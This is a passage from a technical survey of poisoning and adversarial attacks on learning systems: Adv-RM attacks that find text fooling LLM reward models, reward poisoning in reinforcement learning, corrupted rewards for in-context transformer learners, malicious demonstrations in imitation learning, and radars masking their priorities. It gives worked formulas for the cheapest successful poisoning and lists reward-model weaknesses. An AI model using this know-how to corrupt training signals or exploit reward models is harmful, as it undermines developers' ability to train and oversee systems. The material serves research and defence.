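and a much lower reward otherwise. Here $r_1$ is the reward model under attack, $r_2$ is another reward model, and $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt $x$. The weight $\lambda$ is large, between 8 and 12, so the attacker looks for text that $r_1$ scores above average and $r_2$ scores very low.

Adv-RM uses the second model, $r_2$, as a proxy for a response's true quality, which nobody can compute. In a synthetic test where a third model defined quality, disagreement between $r_1$ and $r_2$ had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation with the quality of the attacker's responses (−0.70). Adv-RM misses any bad response that both models score highly.

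Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked human judges whether the highly scored response was worse than the alternative. The judges said it was in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases, so a method designed for small perturbations transferred poorly to this task.

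Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Successful attacks transferred weakly when they involved the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. In Go, by contrast, different programs share the same weakness. The difference may be because Go programs learn in similar ways, or because the attacker of the reward models is rewarded for text on which they disagree.

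Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each adversarial response with a good ordinary one, labelling the ordinary one as preferred, adding about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, and retraining from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. A policy trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic test, the policy's best result improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that it began exploiting the reward model's errors later. The process used about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse.

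Adv-RM is similar in structure to training an RL policy against a learned adversary, but two differences probably make it easier. Adv-RM only adds labelled examples to a supervised dataset, whereas the adversary in RL disrupts the experience from which the policy learns. Adv-RM also does not need to keep a policy competent at a task under attack. It does not protect the finished chat model from malicious prompts, because it repairs only the reward used in training.

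It is encouraging that the attack failed after two rounds, but the early results in Go were similar, with defended programs beating every adversary they had already faced. Training one Adv-RM attacker takes about 8 GPU-days. The new adversary that beat KataGo after its nine rounds of defence trained for about 1,400 GPU-days, on older chips. An attacker who used that much compute against a repaired reward model might well find a new weakness.

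## Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning

An attacker who falsifies what a policy observes has to keep doing so to sustain the attack. Changing the rewards during training can alter the policy itself, so the damage can remain after the attacker has left. This is a risk wherever rewards come from outside the system. A shop's ranking algorithm may learn from purchases, which a dishonest seller can fake. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention that poachers might falsify the feedback to drones that learn where to patrol for them.

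### The smallest change that works

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, treat reward poisoning as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the environment and wants the learner to adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. They look for poisoned rewards $\hat R$ that are as close as possible to the true rewards $R$:

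$$\min_{\hat R}\|\hat R-R\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad G(\pi^\dagger,\hat R)\ge G(\pi,\hat R)+m\quad\text{for every }\pi\ne\pi^\dagger.$$

Here $G(\pi,\hat R)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the poisoned rewards, and $p$ determines how the changes to individual rewards combine into a single measure of the attack's size. The margin $m$ makes the target clearly the best policy, since a learner with slightly inaccurate estimates might otherwise choose another policy with a nearly equal return. The attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm, only that it finds the best policy for the rewards it receives.

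Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. Nika and colleagues later used this condition.

This is because a series of improvements can turn any rival into a neighbour. If the target beats all its neighbours, no change in a single state improves it, so by a standard result in RL it is optimal. If a rival differs from the target in several states, switching to the target's action in at least one of them must raise the rival's return. Otherwise the rival would be the best policy that one can build from its own actions and the target's, which is impossible because the target is one of those policies and has a higher return. Repeating such switches until only one difference is left produces a neighbour with a higher return than the original rival. That neighbour is still at least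 $m$ below the target, so the rival must be too. The argument assumes that every policy visits every state, because a change in a state that the learner never reaches does not affect the return.

Changing the rewards does not affect how often each policy visits each state, so each comparison between policies is a linear inequality in the rewards, and the problem is convex. Rakhsha and colleagues solved it for a chain of 100 states in 0.6 seconds.

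An attacker who can also change the transitions faces a harder problem, and finding an approximate solution for the same chain took 273 seconds. The combined attack could require a much smaller total change than an attack on rewards alone, but this depends on how the two kinds of change are weighted. In these experiments, a unit of change in reward counted three times as much as a unit of change in transition probability. An attack that changed only the transitions was sometimes impossible.

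### A worked example

Suppose a car makes a single decision. The motorway earns a reward of 1.0 and the side road earns 0.6, and the attacker wants the side road to be best by 0.1. If the attacker lowers the motorway's reward by $x$ and raises the side road's by $y$, they need

$$0.6+y\ge 1.0-x+0.1,\quad\text{or}\quad x+y\ge 0.5.$$

The change with the smallest Euclidean size splits this equally, with $x=y=0.25$. The rewards become 0.75 and 0.85, and the size of the change is $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.25^2}\approx 0.35$. If we instead measure the change by the sum of its absolute values, the total is 0.5 however the attacker divides it between the two rewards.

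Now suppose that the motorway leads to a second state, where the car has only one possible action and earns another 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the motorway is worth $1.0+0.9\times0.5=1.45$, while the side road still ends the drive at 0.6. The attacker has to make up a difference of 0.85 and add the margin of 0.1. They can also lower the reward in the second state by some amount $z$, so the condition becomes

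$$x+y+0.9z\ge 0.95.$$

The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is $x=y\approx0.34$ and $z\approx0.30$, with a norm of about 0.57. If the attacker could not change rewards in the second state, the smallest norm would be 0.67.

If the side road led to the second state instead, it would be worth 1.05 and would already be the best choice by 0.05. The attacker would then need to change the rewards by only about 0.03. The immediate rewards are the same in both cases, so they are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could change the policy.

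Rakhsha and colleagues note that their results extend to learners that estimate the environment from a recorded dataset. To attack such a learner, the attacker has to change enough records to shift an average. If the dataset contains 1,000 trips on the motorway, the attacker must reduce their rewards by 250 in total to lower the average by 0.25.

### Poisoning a learner as it learns

In an online attack, the attacker intercepts each reward on its way to the learner, and the smallest change that works offline can add up to a very large total. Suppose the car makes the one-step choice 10,000 times. The attack above changes both rewards by 0.25, so the attacker must alter the reward every time, for a total change of 2,500. The total would be smaller if the attacker left the side road's reward alone and cut the motorway's from 1.0 to 0.5. This change is twice as large, but the attacker makes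 it only when the car takes the motorway. If the learner tries the motorway 200 times before giving up on it, the total is 100.

For this kind of attack, which changes only the rewards of non-target actions, there is an exact formula. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, use it as the starting point for a later attack. In terms of the return, the smallest sufficient cut to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

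$$c(s,a)=\left[Q(s,a)-V(s)+\frac{m}{d(s)}\right]^+.$$

$Q$ and $V$ are the target policy's action values and state values under the true rewards. $d(s)$ is the expected (discounted) number of visits to $s$ under the neighbour that takes $a$ in $s$, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the first two-state example, the motorway has $Q=1.45$, the side road gives $V=0.6$, and the car visits the first state once. The cut is therefore 0.95, which leaves the motorway with an immediate reward of 0.05.

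The attack works best against algorithms that learn well. Many RL algorithms have a no-regret guarantee, meaning that the average reward they lose through mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. Under the poisoned rewards, every departure from the target policy is a mistake, so an algorithm with a stronger guarantee settles on the target sooner and the attacker has to change the rewards less.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker more information. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed the smoothness penalty.) Their victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and updates one entry after each step:

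$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reward, which can be at most $\Delta$ in either direction. An adaptive attacker sees the current table and can work out the $\delta$ that moves an entry just above or just below competing entries. They can also use false rewards to lead the learner to the states where they want to change its behaviour. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the learner to reach those states by chance, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the number of states. The adaptive attack takes polynomial time if $\Delta$ is large and the attacker wants to change behaviour in only a few states.

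If $\Delta$ is small enough, no attack can succeed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that the learner's values eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, so if the best action is worth $g$ more than the action the attacker wants, the attacker needs $\Delta$ to be at least $(1-\gamma)g/2$. They also prove that any $\Delta$ above $(1+\gamma)g/2$ is enough, even if the attack does not adapt. For a gap of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, these limits are 0.02 and 0.38. Between these limits, success depends on the environment and the attack.

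The test environment was a short chain of states in which each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to keep walking into the wall at the opposite end from the goal. A non-adaptive attack with $\Delta=0.2$ left the learner off the target policy for 9,430 of 100,000 steps, and an adaptive attack with $\Delta=1$ reduced this to 30.

These two figures exaggerate the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive attacker could also make changes five times as large. Adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones with $\Delta=0.1$. Adapting helped a lot with $\Delta=1$, where the best adaptive attack took 13 steps, but a change of that size is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. The learning rate of $\alpha=0.9$ also made the attack easier. The attacker can move a table entry by a given amount in one step with a change of that amount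 divided by $\alpha$, so a learner with a rate of 0.1 would need changes nine times as large.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is worth much more than the others. This helps if the attacker can add only a fixed amount to each reward. A shop would not benefit from multiplying all its rewards by ten, because each fake purchase would also count for ten times as much.

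### Attackers who know neither the learner nor the environment

A dishonest seller is unlikely to know how a shop's customers behave or which algorithm ranks its products. Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 attack, U2, works without knowing either, but it needs many learners that face the same task one after another.

U2 sacrifices the first few learners to gather information. It replaces their rewards with 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, whatever they do. Every action then gives the same average reward, so a learner has to try each one many times before it can rule out that one is slightly better. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. Once the attacker has enough data, they work out which environments fit it and choose reward cuts large enough to enforce the target policy in all of them. The remaining learners receive these poisoned rewards.

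Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, with enough learners and enough steps for each, an attacker's average cost can come close to that of one who knew the environment from the start. The proof assumes that the learners have a no-regret guarantee and that every policy visits every state. In practice, the attack would probably be most vulnerable in its first phase, because an operator is likely to notice that the rewards no longer depend on what the system does.

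Rangi and colleagues attack a single learner without knowing the environment. Their attacker estimates the rewards but not the transitions, and makes the reward for every non-target action so low that no possible future rewards could compensate for it. Over $T$ episodes, the total change to the rewards grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average change per episode shrinks as training continues. But some of the false rewards may be large negative numbers, which a system that expects rewards between 0 and 1 could reject.

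### When rewards have to stay in range

Limiting rewards to a fixed range can make an attack impossible. Rangi and colleagues show this with two states and episodes of two steps. The attacker wants the learner to take the first action everywhere:

| State | First action (target) | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Earns 0.25, stays in A | Earns 1, moves to B |
| B | Earns 0.6, stays in B | Earns 1, moves to A |

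From state A, the target policy earns $0.25+0.25=0.5$. The learner can instead move to B and take the first action there. The attacker can lower the reward for the move to zero, but not below. It cannot change the 0.6 reward for the action at B, because that is a target action and Rangi and colleagues do not allow the attacker to alter rewards for target actions. This rival policy therefore earns at least 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the attack fails.

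Both restrictions are necessary. If rewards could be negative, the attacker could set the reward for moving to −0.2, and the rival would earn only 0.4. If the attacker could change the rewards for target actions, they could make the target policy best from either state by lowering the 0.6 to 0.3 and setting both rewards for the second action to zero.

Rangi and colleagues exclude changes to the rewards for target actions because an attacker would have to keep making them after the learner had adopted the target policy. But that is not always necessary. If every episode starts in A, a learner that follows the target policy never reaches B, so the attacker no longer has to change rewards there. The example therefore rules out one important type of attack, but not every attack that keeps rewards bounded and requires little corruption.

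An attacker who can also change the learner's actions can always succeed. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of zero. Every other action then appears to lead to the same states as the target action but earn nothing. This attack needs no knowledge of the environment, and the number of changed actions and the total change in reward both grow roughly as $\sqrt T$.

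The counterexample requires at least two steps. With only one decision, an attacker who can cut the rewards for other actions to zero can make the target action best whenever its own average reward is above zero. RL for chat models often gives one reward for a complete response, which is much like a single decision, so bounded rewards alone should offer little protection there. But if an automatic checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, a wrong answer already has the lowest possible reward, so an attacker who wants wrong answers has to get the checker to accept some of them. These conclusions about chat models are inferences, since Rangi and colleagues analyse small environments with finitely many states and actions.

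### Learners that read their rewards

In all these attacks, the false rewards change what the learner stores during training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies a transformer that false rewards can mislead after training has finished. The transformer uses a record of its past states, actions and rewards to choose its next action. In a new task, its weights stay the same but it improves as the record grows, so false rewards in the record can make it learn the wrong behaviour.

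The starting point is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns by supervised training to predict the best action in many different tasks, using correct answers from an oracle that knows each task. DPT is thus a cloned policy that behaves like an RL learner at deployment. An attacker can corrupt the rewards that DPT observes, whereas ordinary behavioural cloning has no rewards to corrupt.

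The defence, AT-DPT, adds adversarial training. In each of 200 tasks, an attacker uses RL to learn reward changes that lower the transformer's true return, while the transformer learns to predict the oracle's action from the corrupted record. As with perturbed images in behavioural cloning, the attack changes the input but not the correct label.

In the main test, the learner chooses among five options 500 times. Each option has an average reward between 0 and 1, and the attacker can alter 40% of the rewards. The table shows regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would lose about 167. Fixed attackers add the same amount to an option's reward each time, while adaptive ones respond to what the learner has done. Both types of attacker trained against AT-DPT models. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm for such choices, and crUCB is designed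 to resist corrupted rewards.

| Learner | No attack | Random changes | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained against fixed attackers | 14 | 40 | 23 | 88 |
| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 21 | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| DPT | 12 | 37 | 62 | 98 |
| Thompson sampling | 9 | 34 | 106 | 90 |
| crUCB | 16 | 32 | 88 | 85 |

Adversarial training works against the type of attacker used in training. But the version of AT-DPT trained against fixed attackers did about as badly as crUCB against an adaptive one, and neither version beat crUCB when the rewards were corrupted at random. The version trained against adaptive attackers resisted both types of learned attack, but its regret was more than twice that of Thompson sampling when there was no attack.

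AT-DPT probably succeeds partly because it recognises implausible rewards. The attacker's budget allows it to shift the rewards of two options by about 2.1 each, while the true averages lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3. A learner that knows the normal range of rewards can discount such values. Sasnauskas and colleagues also suggest that knowledge of the usual tasks makes implausible corruption ineffective.

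AT-DPT may also have learned patterns in the attacks. In a related test, where each option's reward depended on a few shared features, its regret was 3.9 without an attack and 1.8 under an attack that had trained against a different algorithm. If attackers consistently lower the reward of the best option, their changes may help to reveal which one it is. That would also explain why random changes did more harm than a trained fixed attacker. The attackers in the main test had trained against a different copy of AT-DPT. A new attacker that trained against the finished model might avoid these patterns, as the new adversaries did against KataGo.

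The advantage was smaller in a five-by-five grid with two goals. Under an attack aimed at AT-DPT, the adversarially trained model earned 242 and natural policy gradient, an older RL algorithm without a special defence, earned 237. But natural policy gradient first needed 100 episodes of practice in the environment, while AT-DPT adapted within a single episode. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and the original DPT earned 307.

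The defence also depends on good demonstrations. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the oracle's actions with the second-best option in the five-option task, AT-DPT's regret under attack rose from 24 to 41, still less than half of crUCB's 86. They consider the work relevant to language-model agents, which also learn in context, from text that an attacker may have written. But the model in the five-option task was a four-layer transformer that read numerical rewards, so the experiments do not show that the same training would protect an agent that reads tool outputs or written feedback.

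## Poisoned demonstrations in behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers often collect demonstrations from many people, such as drivers whose cars upload their trips, and cannot check every contributor. If a tenth of the recordings are malicious, the bad data affects single actions in behavioural cloning, while in maximum-entropy IRL it affects averages over whole drives.

### How much weight the attacker gets in each state

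Suppose a share $\delta$ of the recorded steps comes from an attacker and the rest from an honest expert. The expert spends a fraction $d_E(s)$ of its time in state $s$, and the attacker spends a fraction $d_A(s)$ there. Out of $n$ recorded steps, $(1-\delta)\,n\,d_E(s)$ are the expert's steps in that state and $\delta\,n\,d_A(s)$ are the attacker's. A clone that can treat each state separately maximises the log-likelihood by giving each action the same probability as its share of the records there. The cloned policy is therefore a weighted average of the two sources,

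$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)=\left(1-\rho(s)\right)\pi_E(a\mid s)+\rho(s)\,\pi_A(a\mid s),\qquad \rho(s)=\frac{\delta\,d_A(s)}{(1-\delta)\,d_E(s)+\delta\,d_A(s)}.$$

If both sources visit a state equally often, the attacker's weight $\rho(s)$ is just $\delta$. But suppose 10% of the data is malicious, the expert spends 1% of its time in some state, and the attacker spends 50% there. Then

$$\rho(s)=\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.5}=\frac{0.05}{0.059}\approx0.85.$$

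A clone that minimises squared error averages the actions themselves with the same weights. If the expert steers 10 degrees left in this state and the attacker steers 10 degrees right, the clone steers about 7 degrees right.

The attacker cannot outweigh the expert in every state. With $\delta = 10\%$ of the data, they need to visit a state more than nine times as often as the expert to get most of the weight there. Summing over these states shows that the expert spends less than $\delta/(1-\delta)$, or about 11%, of its time in them. The states the attacker can take over therefore make up little of an ordinary drive, but they may include the ones where a mistake is most dangerous.

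The 85% also exaggerates the harm, because the clone rarely reaches this state. At the first step, a perfect clone divides its actions in the same proportions as the data, so it arrives at the next states in the same proportions too, and so on. It therefore spends 5.9% of its time in the state above and takes the attacker's action there in about 5% of all steps. Its return is

$$G(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})=(1-\delta)\,G(\pi_E)+\delta\,G(\pi_A),$$

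which is the average return in the poisoned dataset. This result requires plenty of data, a clone that fits it exactly, and episodes that run to a natural end. (If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the clone also has to know which step it is on.)

Real clones also suffer from compounding errors. If these raised the share of time spent in the poisoned state from 5.9% to 20%, the clone would take the attacker's action in 17% of steps instead of 5%. An attacker would therefore do best to record bad actions in the states a clone tends to reach after small mistakes.

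### How far the attacker moves an average

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the demonstrations only through the feature expectations $\mu$, the average feature counts. The poisoned average is $(1-\delta)\mu_E+\delta\mu_A$, so it differs from the expert's by

$$\delta\,(\mu_A-\mu_E).$$

If the attacker's average is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the learner's target moves by at most $\delta\epsilon$. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w^*$, and the learned policy matches the poisoned average exactly, then the policy's true return falls by at most $\delta\epsilon\|w^*\|_2$. That return equals $(1-\delta)G(\pi_E)+\delta G(\pi_A)$, as it does for the perfect clone.

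Under ideal conditions, the two methods therefore lose the same amount. They differ in where the bad behaviour appears, and in what happens when an engineer trains a policy to maximise the inferred reward. That policy need not match the averages, and the limit of $\delta\epsilon\|w^*\|_2$ no longer applies to it.

### A small grid

The car in this grid starts on the left of row 2 and has to reach the goal on the right. It can take the main road or go round by the side road and over a bridge. Both routes pass a ditch, which ends the drive if the car enters it. A barrier separates the main road from the bridge.

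| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Wall | Ditch | Wall |
| Row 2 | Start | Main road | Goal |
| Row 3 | Side road | Bridge | Side road |
| Row 4 | Wall | Ditch | Wall |

The dataset has 1,000 drives, 900 honest and 100 malicious. Nine of the honest drives cross the bridge, and none of the 900 ends in a ditch. Fifty of the malicious drives take the main road normally, and the other 50 go to the bridge and turn into the ditch there. In total, 59 drives reach the bridge, and 50 of them end in the ditch.

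The IRL learner's two features are whether the drive used the bridge and whether it ended in a ditch. Their averages are 0.059 and 0.05, and the maximum-entropy weights that reproduce them are $\log(0.059/0.941)\approx-2.8$ for the bridge and $\log(0.05/0.95)\approx-2.9$ for a ditch. The table compares the clone with the maximum-entropy policy and a planner that always picks the drive with the highest inferred reward.

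| | Clone | Maximum-entropy policy | Reward-maximising planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bridge | 5.9% | 5.9% | Never |
| Enters the ditch when on the main road | 0% | 5% | Never |
| Enters the ditch when on the bridge | 85% | 5% | Never |
| All drives that end in a ditch | 5% | 5% | None |

The clone learns the poisoned behaviour only where the attacker demonstrated it. Maximum-entropy IRL uses one weight for all ditches, so the 941 drives that safely passed the other ditch also count as evidence about the poisoned one. Sharing the weight also makes the car enter a ditch on the main road, which nobody demonstrated. If roadworks closed the main road, the clone would crash on 85% of its drives and the maximum-entropy policy on 5%.

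This advantage depends on the choice of features. If each ditch has its own feature, the evidence from the main road no longer helps, and IRL infers a reward of $\log(50/9)\approx+1.7$ for entering the ditch by the bridge. The planner still takes the main road, because the low reward for using the bridge outweighs the reward for entering the ditch. But if the main road closes, the planner drives into the ditch every time and does worse than the clone.

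The planner can also magnify a much smaller change. Suppose honest drivers use the bridge on 45% of trips, and every malicious driver uses it and crosses safely. If 10% of the data is malicious, average bridge use rises from 45% to 50.5%, and the clone and the maximum-entropy policy both shift by the same 5.5 percentage points. The inferred weight on the bridge changes from −0.20 to +0.02, so the planner switches from never using the bridge to always using it. The planner switches only because the honest drivers were almost evenly split. If they had used the bridge on 20% of trips, the same attack would have raised the average to 28%, and the planner would have kept its original route.

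Both versions model the demonstrator wrongly, because they treat a mixed group as one person with one reward who makes random mistakes. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes conditions that determine which errors of this general kind each standard behavioural model can tolerate. Other papers fit a better model of the group. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) addresses demonstrators of varying skill, but an unskilled demonstrator, unlike an attacker, is still trying to do the task.

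### Building the worst demonstrator

The most detailed study of malicious demonstrators in IRL is Alipanah's (2025) University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*. Alipanah looks for a policy that earns as little true reward as possible while keeping its average features close to the expert's. The attacker knows the environment, the expert's demonstrations and the true reward weights. This is more than the learner knows, so the results describe a worst case.

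Searching over policies directly would be hard, because a policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities. Alipanah instead searches over $x_t(s,a)$, the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. The return and the average features are then both linear:

$$\min_{x\ge0}\sum_{t,s,a}\gamma^t\,x_t(s,a)\,w^{*\top}f(s)\quad\text{such that}\quad\left\|\sum_{t,s,a}x_t(s,a)\,f(s)-\tilde f\,\right\|_2\le\epsilon .$$

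Here $f(s)$ is the list of features of state $s$, and $\tilde f$ is the average feature count in the expert's demonstrations. Two further constraints ensure that some policy could produce these probabilities. The first step has to follow the environment's starting distribution, and after that the probability of being in each state has to equal the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_a x_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,x_{t-1}(s',a').$$

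The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. Dividing $x_t(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ at step $t$ then gives the attacker's action probabilities, and running that policy produces the false demonstrations. The number of variables grows with the number of states, actions and steps, which confined the tests to small grids.

Alipanah proves that minimising the demonstrator's own return also minimises the learner's return. The proof assumes that the learned policy matches the poisoned averages, so the learner's return is $(1-\delta)G(\pi_E)+\delta G(\pi_A)$, and the attacker controls only the last term. The result need not hold for a reward-maximising planner. In the grid above, demonstrations of driving into the ditch have the lowest return but do not affect the planner's route, while demonstrations with a harmless-looking preference for the bridge can change it completely.

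The similarity limit applies to the attacker's average, so individual trajectories can look very unlike the expert's. Alipanah trained a neural network to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers and plotted the results. The malicious trajectories were clearly separate from the expert's in one environment but overlapped with them in the other. The plots do not give a false-alarm rate, which would have to be measured for a working filter.

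### What 10% malicious data does

Each experiment used 1,000 demonstrations. A fraction $\delta$ came from either the malicious policy or a random policy subject to the same similarity limit, and the rest came from an expert that usually takes the best action. Alipanah ran a standard implementation of maximum-entropy IRL on the mixture, trained a policy from scratch on the inferred reward, and measured that policy's true return.

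CliffWorld is a small grid with a row of cliff squares beside the path. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping into the cliff and −1 for each move, and an episode lasts 10 steps. Four Rooms is a larger map with narrow doorways. The reward there is 1 for reaching the goal, −3 for entering the one hazardous square and −1 for each move, and an episode lasts 50 steps.

In CliffWorld, making 10% of the demonstrations malicious did about as much harm as making 50% of them random. Alipanah also reports that malicious demonstrations, which were optimised, reduced performance by up to three times as much as the same share of random ones. As demonstrations were allowed to deviate further from the expert, the harm from malicious ones grew steadily, while the harm from random ones levelled off.

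*Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) reports that return in CliffWorld drops by about 10 points when 10% of the data is malicious, and describes the return as falling almost linearly with $\delta$ and $\epsilon$. The thesis's plots allow a rough check. The table compares the lowest return marked on each plot at the loosest similarity limits with the return predicted by a straight line from clean data to wholly malicious data. These values are approximate because they come from the scales of plots that also show the spread between runs.

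| Malicious share | CliffWorld, plot | CliffWorld, straight line | Four Rooms, plot | Four Rooms, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | −8 | −8 |
| 25% | −10 | −8 | −20 | −20 |
| 50% | −40 | −32 | −40 | −40 |
| 100% | −80 | −80 | −80 | −80 |

The fit is good in both environments. Making 10% of the data malicious causes roughly 10% of the harm that wholly malicious data would cause. The thesis's abstract calls this harm disproportionately severe, which is true only in comparison with random data. The trained policies seem to behave much as the matching assumption predicts, with no sign that planning greatly magnified the attack. However, averaging over 24 or 30 runs could hide sudden jumps in individual runs.

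The loss of 10 points also depends on a very loose similarity limit, $\epsilon=10$. At $\epsilon=1$, the lowest return marked for wholly malicious data in CliffWorld is 0, so linear interpolation gives a loss of only about 1.6 points when 10% of the data is malicious. If each square counts as a feature, two demonstrators who stayed in one square for all 10 steps, but in different squares from each other, would be only about 14 apart, so a limit of 10 rules out very little. To earn −80 in 10 steps, a policy has to spend most of the episode in the cliff, which anyone watching the demonstration would notice. Alipanah and Pant also say that the harm stays limited, even at high shares of malicious data, when the attacker matches the expert's features closely.

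Alipanah describes Four Rooms as robust except at the highest values of $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, and suggests that its larger map, longer episodes and milder penalties protect it. The penalties may explain most of this, because the limit on the loss, $\delta\epsilon\|w^*\|_2$, grows with the size of the rewards. The loss from wholly malicious data at $\epsilon=1$ is about 16 points in CliffWorld and 3.5 in Four Rooms, a ratio of nearly 5. The gap between the best and worst squares differs by a similar ratio, at 20 points in CliffWorld and 4 in Four Rooms. At the loosest limits tested, which were three times larger in Four Rooms, 10% malicious data reduced performance by similar amounts in both. The results are therefore weak evidence that a bigger environment is safer.

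The thesis tests one algorithm and warns against extending its findings to others. *Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (Alipanah, 2025) briefly describes a later project that attacks adversarial IRL without access to the model's parameters. It reports weaknesses when the learned reward is transferred to a new environment, but gives no figures for the harm.

### Demonstrators who hide their own reward

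Some demonstrators mislead an observer about their own priorities. A military radar, for example, divides its power among the targets it tracks, and an enemy who works out its priorities can predict its behaviour and jam it. Researchers call hiding these priorities from the enemy inverse-inverse reinforcement learning.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses an observer who uses a method from economics instead of maximum entropy. At each time $k$ the observer knows the price vector $c_k$, which gives the cost of each unit of power for each target, and sees the radar's choice $z_k$. The radar has a budget of 1, so $c_k^\top z_k\le1$. A classic theorem by Afriat shows that some utility function explains the choices exactly when there are numbers $u_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$ such that

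$$u_s-u_k\le\lambda_k\,c_k^\top(z_s-z_k)\quad\text{for every pair }k,s.$$

Here $u_k$ is the utility of choice $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the value of a little more budget at time $k$. If $z_s$ would have used less of the budget than $z_k$ at time $k$ and the radar still picked $z_k$, then $z_k$ must have higher utility. A radar that later makes the opposite choice in the same circumstances fails the test.

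The radar's true utility always passes, and the margin by which it passes measures how strongly the choices point to it. To hide, the radar picks a masking level $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and looks for altered choices $\tilde z_k$ that cut the margin $M$ by at least that proportion at the lowest cost in utility:

$$\min_{\tilde z}\sum_k\left[U(z_k)-U(\tilde z_k)\right]\quad\text{such that}\quad c_k^\top\tilde z_k\le1,\quad M(\tilde z)\le(1-\eta)\,M(z).$$

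A small example shows how much utility the radar loses by doing this. Suppose it has a budget of 1 and two targets, its utility is $\sqrt{z_1z_2}$, and the prices are first 1 and 2, then 2 and 1. Its best choice is to spend half the budget on each target, which gives them 0.5 and 0.25 units of power the first time and 0.25 and 0.5 the second. The utility is about 0.354 each time. If the radar instead gave each target a third of a unit both times, its allocation would appear not to depend on prices and the margin would fall to zero. Its utility would be 0.333, a loss of about 6%.

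Krishnamurthy reports that simulated radars, too, can hide much of their strategy by giving up a little performance, although the optimisation is not convex and may find only a local optimum.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an enemy who controls the radar's utility through its probes and wants to learn the radar's budget. The radar hides its budget by exceeding it slightly, so it overspends instead of losing utility. In a simulation with 100 probes, the necessary violation grew with $\eta$, the margin the radar chooses. They describe a small violation as causing a large loss for the enemy's algorithm, but they measure that loss by $\eta$ itself. The simulation shows how much the radar must overspend to reach a given margin, but a test of how badly the enemy then predicts the radar would be better evidence of whether the disguise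 works. They leave open what happens if the enemy knows that the radar is hiding something.

A radar that alters its behaviour to mislead an observer supplies all of the observer's data. If the observer used maximum-entropy IRL, the radar could move the average by the full $\epsilon$ instead of $\delta\epsilon$. But the radar bears the consequences of its altered behaviour, whereas a malicious contributor to a shared dataset loses nothing when the learner fails.

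The disguise would probably be less effective against an observer who used behavioural cloning. It hides the radar's reward but leaves its choices visible, so a clone could still copy them. That would be enough to predict the radar as long as it kept up the disguise and faced familiar probes. The observer would need the reward only to predict how the radar would act in new circumstances.

### What a direct comparison might find

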